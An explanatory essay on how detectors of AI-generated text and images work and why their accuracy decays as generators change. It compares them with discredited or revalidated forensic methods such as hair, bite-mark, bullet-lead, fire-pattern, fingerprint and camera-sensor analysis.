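# Why detectors of AI-generated content lose accuracy, and what the failures of forensic science teach about relying on them

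## What AI detectors do and why forensic science is a fair comparison

An AI detector is a program that scores how likely it is that a text, image, video or sound recording came from an AI model, called the generator. It labels the content "AI" when the score passes a set level. Detectors have spread well beyond the classroom. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) reports that Pangram, a commercial text detector, now has integrations with Gmail and the newsletter service Substack. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, describes people who post detector results on social media to shame writers, journalists and politicians.

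Detectors of this sort work after the fact, on content that carries no deliberate label. In *Detecting AI fingerprints*, Srinivasan (2024) distinguishes them from watermarks, which are hidden patterns that a company deliberately puts into its model's output, and from systems that record a file's origin or keep a copy of everything a model produces. After-the-fact detectors rely only on artifacts, which are regularities in a generator's output that no one put there as a mark and that are not guaranteed to last.

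Police laboratories also work with accidental traces. Examiners have compared hairs, bullets and bite marks for decades, and several of their methods had far less scientific support than courts had assumed. That history is useful for deciding how much to trust an AI detector, provided AI detection and forensic science are alike in the ways that matter.

### Two kinds of text detector

Most text detectors either measure how predictable the words are or learn the difference between human and AI writing from examples.

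The predictability approach is the older one. A language model is a program that, given the start of a text, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) After "the capital of France is", nearly all the probability goes to "Paris"; after "my uncle collects", it spreads over thousands of words. To score a finished text, the detector runs it through a language model and notes the probability of each word that the writer actually used. The usual summary is called perplexity. If the text has N words and the model gave them the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

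perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

A perplexity of 11 means that the model's prediction of each word was, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 11 equally likely words.

AI text tends to have lower perplexity than human text. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) measured this with the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. On one collection of questions, the human answers had a median perplexity of 44 and ChatGPT's answers a median of 11. On another, with answers from the open model Mistral-7B, the medians were 40 and 18. Larger measuring models gave lower perplexities for both human and AI text, but the ratio between them stayed about the same. Both generators are now old, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the method than for describing current models. The paper attributes the gap to training that pushes generators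 towards fluent, high-probability wording. A detector that treats high perplexity as the sign of a machine, on the intuition that machine prose should look odd, therefore does worse than a coin toss.

A weakness of perplexity is that people who write plain, formulaic prose also get low scores. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) notes that users of a generator can also change the score by adjusting the settings that control how random its word choices are. DetectGPT, a more elaborate method from 2023, makes many small edits to a passage and checks how its probability changes. Generated text tends to sit at a local peak in probability, so most edits make it less probable, while the drop is usually smaller for human text.

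The other kind of detector is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into categories. The developer usually starts with a language model that has already learned a good deal about English, such as RoBERTa, and trains it further on thousands or millions of texts marked "human" or "AI". The developer does not specify which features the model should use.

Much therefore depends on the samples. In the standard method, as Ren and colleagues describe it, developers collect human writing from before 2022, when few people had access to capable generators, and ask a language model to rewrite each piece, producing an AI "mirror" on the same subject. The pairing matters because a classifier will use any difference between the human and AI samples. AI answers tend to be longer than human ones, for example, so Baidya and colleagues matched each human answer with an AI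 answer within 20% of its length. Otherwise, their classifier might have learned only to tell long answers from short ones. Pangram's developers also repeatedly search for texts near the boundary between the two categories and add them to the training data.

Ren and colleagues report that classifiers distinguish human from AI text with over 99% accuracy, sometimes from a single sentence, when the test material resembles the training material. Most detectors now in commercial use are trained classifiers like these.

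In practice the two approaches overlap. One of the detectors that Baidya and colleagues built is a classifier that uses more than 60 measurements, including how much perplexity varies from sentence to sentence and how often stock AI phrases appear. Researchers call predictability methods "zero-shot" because they need no training for the task, but *C-ReD* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese text, points out that they typically still use labelled data to turn their raw numbers into probabilities. So both kinds usually depend on samples taken from particular generators at a particular time.

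Detectors for images, video and audio are mostly classifiers too, trained on real and generated media instead of essays. They have more information to use than text detectors do. A picture contains millions of pixel values that no viewer inspects one by one, and in a realistic fake those values can contain small imperfections that a machine can detect. With text, as Srinivasan puts it, "what you read is all there is", so he expected text detectors to do worse.

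### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A detector produces a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and labels content as AI-generated if the score is above a threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold, and raising it means that less human work is wrongly flagged but more AI-generated content is missed.

Two numbers describe the outcome. The false positive rate is the share of human-made items that the detector flags as AI. The detection rate is the share of AI-made items that it flags; research papers call this the true positive rate. In symbols, with s for the score and τ for the threshold:

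false positive rate = Pr(s ≥ τ, given that a human made the item)

detection rate = Pr(s ≥ τ, given that AI made the item)

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 human texts and 1,000 AI texts. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Human texts flagged | AI texts flagged | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 980 | 10% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 940 | 3% | 94% |
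| 0.9 | 5 | 800 | 0.5% | 80% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 results in 25 fewer false accusations against human writers, but 140 more AI texts go undetected. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 40 more AI texts, but 70 more people are falsely accused. Neither change makes the program better or worse at distinguishing AI text from human text. A threshold could avoid both errors only if every AI text scored higher than every human text.

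Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, recommend a high detection threshold where false accusations do more harm and a low one where missed AI text does. A website clearing out fake reviews can perhaps accept deleting a few real ones, but a false accusation does more harm at a university that expels students.

Published accuracy figures often omit the threshold. A common one is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one test, Baidya and colleagues took a RoBERTa classifier trained on ChatGPT's answers and applied it to another model's answers to a different set of questions. Its AUROC was 0.86, but with the threshold low enough to catch 95% of the AI texts, it also flagged 41% of the human ones.

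A score of 0.7 does not mean there is a 70% chance that AI wrote the text. Jabarian and Imas looked for the threshold that gave the widest gap between detection rate and false positive rate. For the commercial detector OriginalityAI, it was 0.003 on novels and 0.72 on résumés. Users can also mistake Pangram's percentage for a measure of certainty, when it is the proportion of a passage that the tool classifies as AI-generated or AI-assisted. When a Reuters Institute journalist submitted a short ChatGPT answer about fun science facts, Pangram correctly labelled it "100% AI generated", but with low confidence.

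### Feature comparison

The forensic counterpart to AI detection is the feature-comparison method. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the council of scientists and engineers that advised President Obama (PCAST), defines this as a procedure by which an examiner tries to determine whether a sample from, say, a crime scene is associated with a sample from a known source, based on similar features. The known source might be a suspect's hair, shoe or gun.

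Firearms examiners try to determine whether a particular gun fired a bullet. Manufacturers cut spiral grooves into a gun barrel to make the bullet spin, and the cutting tools and later wear leave small imperfections in the metal that scratch each bullet on its way out. An examiner first checks the features fixed by the gun's design. If those differ, the examiner rules out the gun. If they agree, the examiner compares the fine scratches on the crime-scene bullet and a test-fired one under a microscope, and decides whether they agree well enough to declare that both bullets came from the same gun.

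"Well enough" means meeting a threshold, which PCAST calls the matching rule. PCAST describes the same tradeoff, in which a rule that is too strict misses true matches and one that is too lax produces false ones. It also asks for the same two numbers, the false positive rate and the detection rate, which it calls "sensitivity".

In both AI detection and forensic science, someone treats a trace as a sign of its source, and the people who must act on the conclusion usually can't check it themselves. PCAST gives the example of an expert who tells a jury that the third exon of the DYNC1H1 gene is exactly 174 nucleotides long in two DNA samples. More than 99.9% of people have a fragment of that size, but a jury that didn't know this could find the match damning. PCAST concludes that an examiner's statement that two samples match is "scientifically meaningless" unless someone has measured how often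 such matches occur by coincidence. A dean who learns that an essay scored 0.97 on an AI detector is in much the same position as that jury, because the dean can't tell from the score alone how often human-written essays score as high.

Detectors are easier to test than human examiners, because their developers can run them on thousands of labelled texts in an afternoon. Many forensic techniques grew out of observation and experience, without experiments to test their reliability, as the National Academies' *Descriptions of Some Forensic Science Disciplines* recounts. But a trained classifier is about as opaque as an expert's intuition. Any method, however opaque, can still be tested by trying it on items of known origin and counting the mistakes, as the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025) explains to judges.

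### Where the comparison strains

Forensic examiners usually want to know which individual source left a mark, such as a particular gun or a particular person's teeth. AI detectors are meant to identify the class of source. Forensic science separates class characteristics from individual ones. A class characteristic can place an item in a group but can't single out one member of it, according to *Characteristics(s), Class*, a lexicon entry from NIST, the US standards institute. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, gives the width of a screwdriver's tip as an example. Individual characteristics, such as the scratches from one worn barrel, have the potential to tell one member of the group from the rest.

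In one respect this helps detectors, because they claim less. The National Academies' guide warns that a method may be valid for showing that two bullets came from the same brand and model of gun but not for showing that they came from the same gun. The claim that a machine wrote a text is closer to the first, less specific kind.

But the other class, "human", includes everyone who has ever written anything. A firearms examiner can test-fire the suspect's gun, but a typical detector has no sample of the accused student's earlier prose and compares the essay with what it learned from other people's writing. Evidence about a class is then used to accuse an individual. An editor who suspects a reporter and checks the reporter's old articles for a change in style is doing something closer to forensic feature comparison than the detector is.

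The other difference is that AI generators change every few months. Human hair and teeth are the same as they were thirty years ago, so a sound study of how often examiners misjudge them stays useful. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on text from GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and newer models have since replaced all four. They did not expect their results to last, and proposed routine public audits similar to the stress tests that regulators run on banks.

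Developers of AI detectors face a problem that bite-mark examiners did not, because new generators can change the features a detector looks for within months. Some of the people a detector is meant to catch are also trying to evade it. Is detection that relies on the artifacts generators leave therefore self-defeating, as generators improve and their users adapt? And what should someone have to show about a detector now, before anyone relies on its results?

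## How four forensic methods lost their standing

Forensic laboratories also had to work out what evidence a method needs before anyone relies on it, and most did so decades late, when DNA analysis forced them to. Once laboratories could compare DNA reliably, defence lawyers used it to reopen old convictions. By 2016, according to PCAST, DNA evidence had cleared 342 convicted people in the United States, including 20 sentenced to death. In many of those cases, an expert had told the jury that a hair, a bullet or a bite mark pointed to the defendant. PCAST describes the errors as systemic, because examiners had claimed accuracy that no one had seriously tested.

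### Hair comparison

Kirk Odom, of Washington, went to prison for a 1981 rape. The victim had identified him, and an FBI specialist testified that a hair on her nightgown was consistent with his. Some thirty years later, DNA tests showed that neither the hair nor the semen from the scene was Odom's. A judge overturned the conviction in 2012.

A hair examiner compares two hairs under a microscope and, if there are no significant differences, reports that they could have come from the same person. That report is useful evidence only if hairs from different people seldom look alike. For a long time, the main evidence that they seldom do was a 1974 Canadian study in which one examiner compared 861 head hairs from 100 people. The examiner failed to distinguish the hairs in only nine of the 370,230 pairs, which is less than one false match in 40,000.

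But the examiner knew that every pair came from two different people, and so had a reason to keep looking until a difference turned up. The study also included no pairs from the same head. In 1990 two researchers at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police's laboratory ran a similar study with two examiners and added same-person pairs. The examiners made no false matches, but both matched only two of the 15 same-person pairs. Anyone can avoid false matches by almost never declaring a match, just as a detector with its threshold set near 1 flags almost nothing.

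The better test used the FBI's own files. In *Correlation of microscopic and mitochondrial DNA analysis of hairs*, Houck and Budowle (2002) compared 170 microscopic hair examinations from 1996 to 2000 with DNA results. Examiners had found a match in 80 of them, and DNA ruled out nine of those matches, or 11%.

Houck and Budowle took this as good news, writing that "only nine" matches had failed and that the study showed the microscope was useful, especially in combination with DNA. PCAST called the study a landmark for the opposite reason, because one wrong match in nine is far more than one in 40,000. The figures support both readings, but a jury that had heard only "the hairs match" would have needed to know that nine such matches in the study were wrong.

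The 11% is the share of declared matches that were wrong. It is not a false positive rate, because the study did not count how many hairs from different people the examiners correctly told apart. The 11% may also be too low, because the study used mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child and so can't distinguish between relatives on the mother's side.

### What examiners told juries

Testimony about a match can be wrong even when the match is correct. In 2012 the FBI and the Justice Department began to review old trial transcripts, after DNA exonerated three men whom FBI hair examiners had helped to convict. NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), a joint announcement by the two agencies, the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, gives the early results. Examiners' testimony helped the prosecution in 268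 trials, and it included erroneous statements in 257 of them (96%). Of the 28 examiners, 26 made such statements in testimony or laboratory reports. At least 35 of the defendants were sentenced to death, 33 of them after flawed testimony, and nine of the 35 had already been executed.

The reviewers checked the examiners' wording and did not re-examine the hairs. According to PCAST, they counted it as an error if an examiner said or implied that a hair came from the defendant and nobody else, gave a probability for the match that no one had the data to calculate, or cited the number of cases they had worked on as if it showed how reliable the match was. The FBI had also taught several hundred state and local examiners in two-week courses, and the course material contained some of the same language.

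Witnesses in other fields made claims similar to those of hair examiners. PCAST found some who had called themselves "100 percent certain" or put the chance of error at "essentially zero". Firearms examiners had tied a bullet to one gun "to the exclusion of every other firearm in the world".

The FBI has stopped making such statements about hair and now uses mitochondrial DNA alongside the microscope. In January 2016 a Massachusetts judge threw out George Perrot's conviction, partly because of the FBI's admissions. Yet that year the Justice Department circulated draft guidelines whose supporting paper still called hair comparison "a valid and reliable scientific methodology". The paper relied on the 1974 study and cited the 2002 one only for the roughly 88% of matches that DNA had not ruled out.

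### Bite marks

A bite-mark examiner compares an injury with a suspect's teeth. The method assumes that people's front teeth differ enough to tell them apart, and that skin records the difference.

Examiners could support the first assumption with a 1984 paper, which reported 12 measurements from each of 397 bites in wax and put the chance that two bites would agree on all 12 at less than one in six trillion. The researchers reached that figure by multiplying the probabilities of agreement on each measurement. Even moderate probabilities give a tiny product. If each of 12 features agreed by chance in one out of 12 pairs of people, the chance of all 12 agreeing would come out at about one in nine trillion. But this multiplication is valid only if the features are independent, and the researchers had no evidence that they were. A crowded jaw, for example, can push several teeth out of line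 together. The researchers also didn't compare the 397 bites with one another to see whether any matched.

Researchers made that comparison in 2010, using laser scans of 344 sets of teeth. They found 32 pairs that agreed on five teeth, although by the 1984 reasoning the chance of finding even one was below one in a million.

Skin also proved to be an unreliable record of bites. In 2009 and 2010, researchers made bites with known teeth, in one experiment on human cadavers, and found that the skin distorted the marks badly and differently each time. The 2010 team concluded that examiners could not reliably use such marks to include or exclude a suspect. In another 2010 test, examiners saw marks that a biting machine had made on live pigs. When the teeth responsible were not among the choices, board-certified examiners still named one of the wrong sets 17% of the time. Similar errors had appeared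 in a 1975 test on pig skin, in which two examiners wrongly attributed 28% of the photographs when the bite was fresh and 84% a day later.

The American Board of Forensic Odontology, the professional body for bite-mark examiners, showed 100 photographs of injuries to 38 of its certified members. They were unanimous in only four cases on whether there was enough evidence to say if the injury was a human bite.

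*Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2023), a review of the whole field for NIST, covered more than 400 publications. According to NIST's summary of the draft, the review found no adequate support for the two assumptions about teeth and skin, or for the assumption that examiners can read the marks accurately. The national committee that writes standards for forensic dentistry then stopped developing standards for bite-mark comparison (*Is "Bitemark Analysis" Better than "Bitemark Comparisons"?*, 2023). Texas's forensic science commission had already recommended in 2016 that courts stop hearing bite-mark identifications for the time being.

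Forensic dentists objected. *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video*, from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, accuses the reviewers of misusing terms, generalising too broadly and consulting too few dentists about their conclusions. NIST did bring forensic dentists together with statisticians and lawyers at a meeting in 2019, and more consultation would not change the error rates in the experiments.

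### Bullet lead

From the 1960s until 2005, the FBI measured the trace elements in bullets from crime scenes and compared them with those in unused cartridges that police had found on a suspect. If the compositions matched, examiners inferred that the bullets came from the same box.

PCAST reports that a 2004 National Research Council review, commissioned by the FBI, found the laboratory method reliable but not the inference drawn from it. That inference depended on each batch of molten lead having a unique composition, and on manufacturers keeping bullets from different batches apart. In practice, a batch that the test could not subdivide might yield anywhere from 12,000 to more than 35 million bullets, enough to fill between 240 and more than 700,000 boxes of 50 cartridges. The reviewers also could not rule out that lead poured at another time and place would look the same in the test.

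The FBI stopped using bullet lead analysis in September 2005. It said it still "firmly supports the scientific foundation" of the technique, but that bullets were made and sold in too many different ways for a match to be reliable.

This is the forensic case most like a perplexity score, which a program can also calculate precisely without showing how common that score is among human writers.

### Burn patterns

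Fire investigators used to treat deep, irregular charring on a floor as evidence of arson. Because flames rise, they reasoned that a floor would char this way only if someone had poured petrol on it. They didn't account for flashover, the moment when the gases under a ceiling get hot enough to ignite nearly everything in the room at once, including the floor.

In 1990 six people died in a house fire on Lime Street in Jacksonville, Florida, and prosecutors charged Gerald Lewis. Their experts, John Lentini and John DeHaan, then furnished a nearly identical house on the same street and set it on fire without any accelerant. The room reached flashover in under five minutes, and the floor showed the patterns that were thought to prove arson. The prosecutors dropped the case.

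Nobody had measured how well investigators could find where a fire had started, either. At a 2005 seminar in Las Vegas, agents of the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives set fire to two furnished rooms and let each burn for about two minutes after flashover. They then asked 53 investigators which quarter of each room the fire had started in. Three got the first room right, and three got the second right. Guessing would have produced about 13 correct answers per room.

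The US National Fire Protection Association's guide for investigators, first issued in 1992, now warns against inferring a poured liquid from floor patterns alone.

### DNA and fingerprints survived testing

Courts welcomed DNA evidence as infallible in the late 1980s, although laboratories had no validated way to decide whether two patterns matched or to estimate how often a match would arise by chance. In 1989 a New York court spent 15 weeks examining the DNA evidence against a janitor accused of killing a woman in the Bronx. Experts for both sides eventually agreed that the evidence was unreliable, and the judge excluded it.

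Scientists then rebuilt the method around a set of places on the genome chosen in advance. The standard American set had 13 when PCAST wrote. At each place, a person has two DNA fragments, one from each parent, whose lengths vary from person to person. Machines measure these lengths so precisely that an error would have to be ten times the usual size to confuse one possible length with the next. Two samples match if all the lengths agree.

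The FBI also measured how common each length was, at first in about 200 people from each of six population groups. If two lengths have frequencies p and q, then

share of people who carry that pair = 2pq

or p² if both fragments have the same length. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, for instance, 4% of people carry the pair. Multiplying such shares across all 13 places usually gives a chance of less than one in 10 billion that an unrelated person would match.

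This is the same multiplication that went wrong with teeth, but here scientists checked whether the features were independent, found that they weren't quite, and adjusted the formula. The National Research Council estimated in 1996 that the result could still be off by a factor of ten, and later work at NIST suggested the error could be larger. Odds of one in 10 billion would remain very long even after an error of that size.

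Human error is a bigger danger. German police spent years looking for a woman whose DNA had turned up at more than 40 crime scenes, but the DNA came from a worker at the factory that made the cotton swabs used to collect samples.

PCAST gives some credit for the repair to judges who excluded the evidence until it was reliable, and some to the many molecular biologists outside forensic science who used the same techniques and could see what was wrong.

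Fingerprint examiners had claimed even greater accuracy. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit put its error rate at one in 11 million cases. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, an FBI examiner matched a print to an innocent man in Oregon with "100 percent certainty". A second examiner, who knew the first one's answer, confirmed the match, and the man spent two weeks in custody.

The FBI eventually responded by measuring how often examiners declare false matches. In a study published in 2011, its scientists and their collaborators gave 169 examiners pairs of prints whose origin the researchers knew, and drew the non-matching prints from the closest lookalikes in a database of 58 million. Examiners declared six false matches in 3,628 conclusive comparisons, or 0.17%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as one in 306. A study by the Miami-Dade police found a much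 higher rate, with 42 false matches in 995 comparisons, although 35 of those may have been clerical errors. Both rates are far above one in 11 million. Courts still admitted fingerprint evidence, and juries can now hear an error rate for it.

The FBI later moved to a bigger database with a better search system, which raised the concern that searches might turn up prints from different people that were more alike than any the examiners had faced before. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, ran the test again with 156 examiners. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, count 11,394 responses to non-matching pairs, of which 0.2% were false matches, a rate not visibly higher than in the earlier test. One examiner made most of the errors, and no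 two examiners made the same one.

### Camera noise, a method that did decay

For a forensic method that worked and then stopped working because the source changed, the closest precedent is the identification of cameras.

No two image sensors are quite alike. Small manufacturing flaws make each pixel read slightly too bright or too dark, by a constant proportion, in every picture the camera takes. To recover this pattern, an analyst takes a few dozen photographs from the camera, smooths each one with software and keeps the noise that the smoothing removed. With I for a pixel's brightness in a photograph and W for the noise left at that pixel, the estimate from n photographs is

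sensor pattern = (W₁I₁ + W₂I₂ + … + WₙIₙ) / (I₁² + I₂² + … + Iₙ²)

which is the proportion by which the pixel tends to read high or low. The analyst then lays the pattern over the noise from a disputed photograph and checks whether the two line up. The score compares the strength of the agreement at the best alignment with the average strength at other alignments. Researchers settled on 60 as the threshold for a match.

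Unlike bite-mark analysis, this method had been seriously tested, including in a 2009 trial on about a million images. On the cameras of the time, false matches stayed below 0.1%. Police forces adopted it, and it has been used as evidence in an American federal court.

Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020), in *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness*, repeated the test on newer devices. They collected more than 33,000 photographs from Flickr, taken with 45 phone models and 25 camera models. They compared photographs with the sensor patterns of other people's devices of the same model, so every match was false.

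| Phone | False matches at the threshold of 60 |
|---|---|
| iPhone 8 Plus | 0% |
| iPhone 11 Pro | 8.5% |
| iPhone 11 Pro Max | 0% |
| Samsung Galaxy S9 | 0% |
| Samsung Galaxy S10 (12 megapixels) | 18.1% |
| Huawei P20 Lite | 1.1% |
| Huawei P20 Pro | 28.6% |

Some of these samples are small, and the P20 Pro figure comes from only two people's phones. The problem also does not follow release dates neatly, since the worst phone in the study, at 48.4%, was a Nokia from 2012. Still, false matches, once rare, had become something an analyst should expect on several popular phones, though many others remained fine. Raising the threshold would not have solved the problem, because false matches often scored higher than the typical true match.

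Before saving a picture, phones now merge several exposures, blur backgrounds and sharpen detail, increasingly with AI. Some of this processing leaves a pattern shared by every phone of the same model, which the analyst's software mistakes for the one unique to a single phone. On the iPhone 11 Pro, most false matches came from portrait mode. Iuliani and colleagues could not explain the Samsung results, but *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río, 2025) later traced false matches on several Samsung models to diagonal patterns that are absent from raw, unprocessed images. Editing software can also cause false matches, as Butora and Bas found with Adobe's in *The Adobe Hidden Feature and its Impact on Sensor Attribution* (2024).

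In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?* (2026), Loison, Bammey and colleagues tested 30 recent phones, sorted into eight groups by model and software version. To hold false matches to 5%, they had to raise the match threshold from 60 to between 213 and 2,652, depending on the group. At those thresholds, the method missed most true matches in several groups, and it caught only 11.2% on one set of iPhone 17 Pro Max phones.

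They then changed the score by subtracting each photograph's average match with the other phones in the group, which removes much of what the phones have in common. Detection on those iPhones rose to 93.8%, because the photographs still contained each phone's individual pattern beneath the shared one. Detection improved in all eight groups, though in one Samsung group it rose only from 30% to 44%.

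The corrected score doesn't yet solve the problem. No group had more than six phones, a 5% false positive rate is far too high for a criminal case, and the score works only if the true source is among the phones compared. Loison and colleagues themselves say it isn't ready for casework.

### Which of these failures can happen to AI detectors

The methods failed for different reasons. Matching traits in hair and bullet lead were more common than examiners had assumed, as was floor charring, which accidental fires also produce. In bite-mark analysis and in locating where a fire began, practitioners had not measured their accuracy or had ignored the few existing measurements. The accuracy of camera identification had been measured, but only before cameras changed.

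An AI detector can fail in any of these ways. Like charring on a floor, low perplexity can have innocent causes. A developer who tests a detector on too few people who write plainly will underestimate how common low perplexity is in human writing.

Failing to measure a detector's accuracy is harder to excuse than failing to measure a bite-mark examiner's, because software is cheap to test. But a low error rate on one collection of essays does not show how often the detector will be wrong about lab reports, or about the work of students writing in a second language. Even if the developer has run many tests on essays, a university that relies on those results to judge other kinds of writing is using an untested method.

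The camera case is the best guide to what happens when the source changes. False matches increased there because other people's phones began to resemble the suspect's. A new AI generator instead changes the material a detector is meant to catch, so the more obvious danger is that the detector misses it. False accusations could also increase if human writing becomes more like the machine's, for instance because people polish their drafts with AI tools.

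Hair comparison, bite marks, bullet lead and burn patterns were no more reliable in 1985 than in 2005; only the testing changed. These cases are good reasons to test a detector before trusting it, but they don't show whether detection must fail as generators improve. Only the camera evidence bears on that question, and it is mixed. The standard score stopped working on many new phones, but a different calculation recovered much of the lost signal.

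## What an artifact is, and why artifacts disappear

An artifact is a regular pattern that the generation process leaves in content, though no one intended it and it serves no purpose. Something similar happens with portrait mode on iPhones. Apple's engineers wanted a blurred background, and the software that blurs it also leaves a pattern in the photograph.

To be of use to a detector, the regularity must also be more common in AI content than in human content. If f stands for the feature,

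Pr(f, given that AI made the item) > Pr(f, given that a human made the item)

Chatbots end their sentences with full stops, but so does nearly everyone else.

A regularity counts as an artifact only if generation caused it, which excludes much of what classifiers learn. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 30 measurable features of writing, such as vocabulary size and ease of reading, using two public collections of human and AI text. The classifiers scored 0.97 on one collection and 0.80 on the other, where 1 means no errors, but they relied on markedly different features in each. Much of the human writing in the first collection was fiction, some of it from the online library Project Gutenberg, and some came from people whom researchers had told to disguise their style. The human writing in the second came from sources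 such as Wikipedia and Reddit. A classifier that separates old novels from chatbot prose may have learned mostly differences that come from the choice of sources. Those differences aren't artifacts, and they stop helping as soon as the detector is used on other material, even if generators never change.

### Five artifacts and what became of them

The best-studied artifact in images comes from upsampling, the step in which a generator enlarges a small grid of numbers. A common way to double a row of pixels is to insert a zero between each pair of neighbours and then apply a filter. A row of 5, 5, 5 becomes 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, and the filter replaces each zero with half of its left neighbour plus half of its right, which gives an even row of fives. But the generator learns its filters from data, and they are seldom exact. If the filter takes 0.45 of each neighbour instead of 0.5, the row becomes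 5, 4.5, 5, 4.5, 5, with every second pixel a little too dark.

A viewer won't notice, but a Fourier transform will show it, because that calculation breaks a picture down into repeating patterns from coarse to fine. If X(ω) is the strength of the pattern at frequency ω in the small row, inserting zeros gives

Y(ω) = X(2ω)

so a copy of the picture's coarse structure turns up again among the finest detail, and an imperfect filter leaves some of it behind. Zhang, Karaman and Chang described these copies in 2019 and trained a classifier to find them in pictures from generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the leading type of image generator.

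Engineers had their own reasons to fix the problem. In 2021 researchers at Nvidia rebuilt their GAN's upsampling with much more careful filters because, in animations, hair and skin texture seemed to stick to the screen while the face moved beneath it. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and clean it up step by step, then replaced GANs for most purposes. The artifact changed form and often weakened, but it persisted. When Corvi and colleagues examined several diffusion models in 2022, they still found frequency patterns, strong in some models and faint in others.

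Odd blinking disappeared more quickly. In 2018 Li, Chang and Lyu, at the University at Albany, noticed that people in face-swap videos hardly ever blinked, whereas an adult at rest blinks about 17 times a minute. This happened because the software had learned from photographs, and few published photographs show people with their eyes shut. Adding pictures of closed eyes to the training data fixed this. Within weeks of posting their draft, the researchers received links to fakes that blinked.

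Malformed hands were the best-known sign of an AI picture in 2022. The usual explanation is that hands take up little of most photographs, are often partly hidden and can take many positions, so a model learned that a finger tends to have another finger beside it before it learned that a hand has five. In March 2023 the company Midjourney released a version of its image generator that drew hands far better, and other developers followed. Extra fingers still appear occasionally, but their absence stopped being evidence that a picture is real long ago.

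Chatbot prose has its own habits, and its use of "delve" and the em dash became notorious. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and the word "quietly" as current examples. According to Gizmodo's *How Much Should You Trust AI Detection Tools?*, developers try to remove such habits almost as soon as users complain about them online, as happened with em dashes. Where the habits come from matters for whether detection has a future.

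The last case is low perplexity, or predictable wording, which the older text detectors rely on. In 2019 a tool called GLTR coloured each word by how predictable it was, which helped people recognise machine-generated text, as Pudasaini and colleagues recount. Machine-generated text has lower perplexity than human text as a by-product of training that favours likely wording, and the difference was still there when Baidya and colleagues measured it. Of the five cases, this one fits the definition of an artifact least well, because predictable wording serves a purpose by making prose easy to read. It counts as an artifact only in the sense that no one chose it as a sign of origin.

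### The argument that artifacts destroy themselves

The history of hands and blinking suggests why some people think detection is bound to defeat itself. Visible artifacts are defects in the product, so developers train them away. Some training methods even penalise a generator directly for anything that a second program can use to tell its output from real content. Any given artifact is therefore temporary, and a detector that depends on it will eventually fail.

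The examples of hands and blinking support the claim that a visible artifact is a defect. The other examples fit less well, because customers don't complain about a pattern that only a Fourier transform can show, and most of them like predictable prose. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who founded a company that detects deepfakes, told Gizmodo that the signs he relies on have become steadily subtler as generators have matured. This is consistent with commercial pressure removing the obvious signs and leaving the rest.

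An artifact that no one can see is safe from deliberate repair, but developers can still remove it by accident. The Nvidia team was trying to improve animation, and the companies that moved from GANs to diffusion models wanted better pictures. Both changes altered the frequency patterns that detectors used. A new chatbot may differ from the old one in training data, size and house style, and any of those differences can change patterns in its writing that no one had listed.

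The training method that penalises detectable differences is the one behind GANs, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. Two programs learn together. A generator G turns random numbers z into pictures, and a discriminator D looks at a picture and gives the probability that it is real. The discriminator adjusts itself to raise the following quantity, and the generator adjusts itself to lower it:

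average of ln D(x) over real pictures x + average of ln(1 − D(G(z))) over generated ones

A fake that the discriminator gives a 10% chance of being real adds ln 0.9, or about −0.1. A fake given a 50% chance adds ln 0.5, or about −0.7, which is better for the generator because it is trained to lower the total. If fake faces had mismatched earrings and real ones didn't, the discriminator would learn to use earrings to tell them apart, and the generator could then lower the total by making the earrings match.

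Training a GAN's generator against a discriminator removes only the artifacts which that discriminator detects, so a different detector can still find others. Researchers found frequency patterns in GAN pictures even though this training seems designed to eliminate such traces. Schwarz, Liao and Geiger investigated why in 2021. They found that discriminators had trouble with frequencies that are only faintly present in a picture, and that shrinking the picture inside the discriminator could weaken what the generator learned from it.

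Most chatbots learn without a discriminator. They learn to predict the next word and then to give answers that people, or programs standing in for people, rate highly. Neither step directly penalises text for being recognisable as AI. Developers could add such a penalty, but the main products did not get their style from one.

The argument supports only a weaker conclusion. Visible artifacts tend to disappear quickly, and invisible ones may disappear at any time, so it would be rash to build a detector on any single one. It doesn't follow that every regularity must disappear, especially one that users like.

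### Why new habits replace old ones

The main objection to the self-destruction argument is that training which removes old artifacts also creates new ones. The clearest mechanism is preference training. People compare pairs of answers, a scoring program learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chatbot towards higher scores while discouraging it from straying too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard formulation, the best compromise is

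new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly the developer discourages straying.

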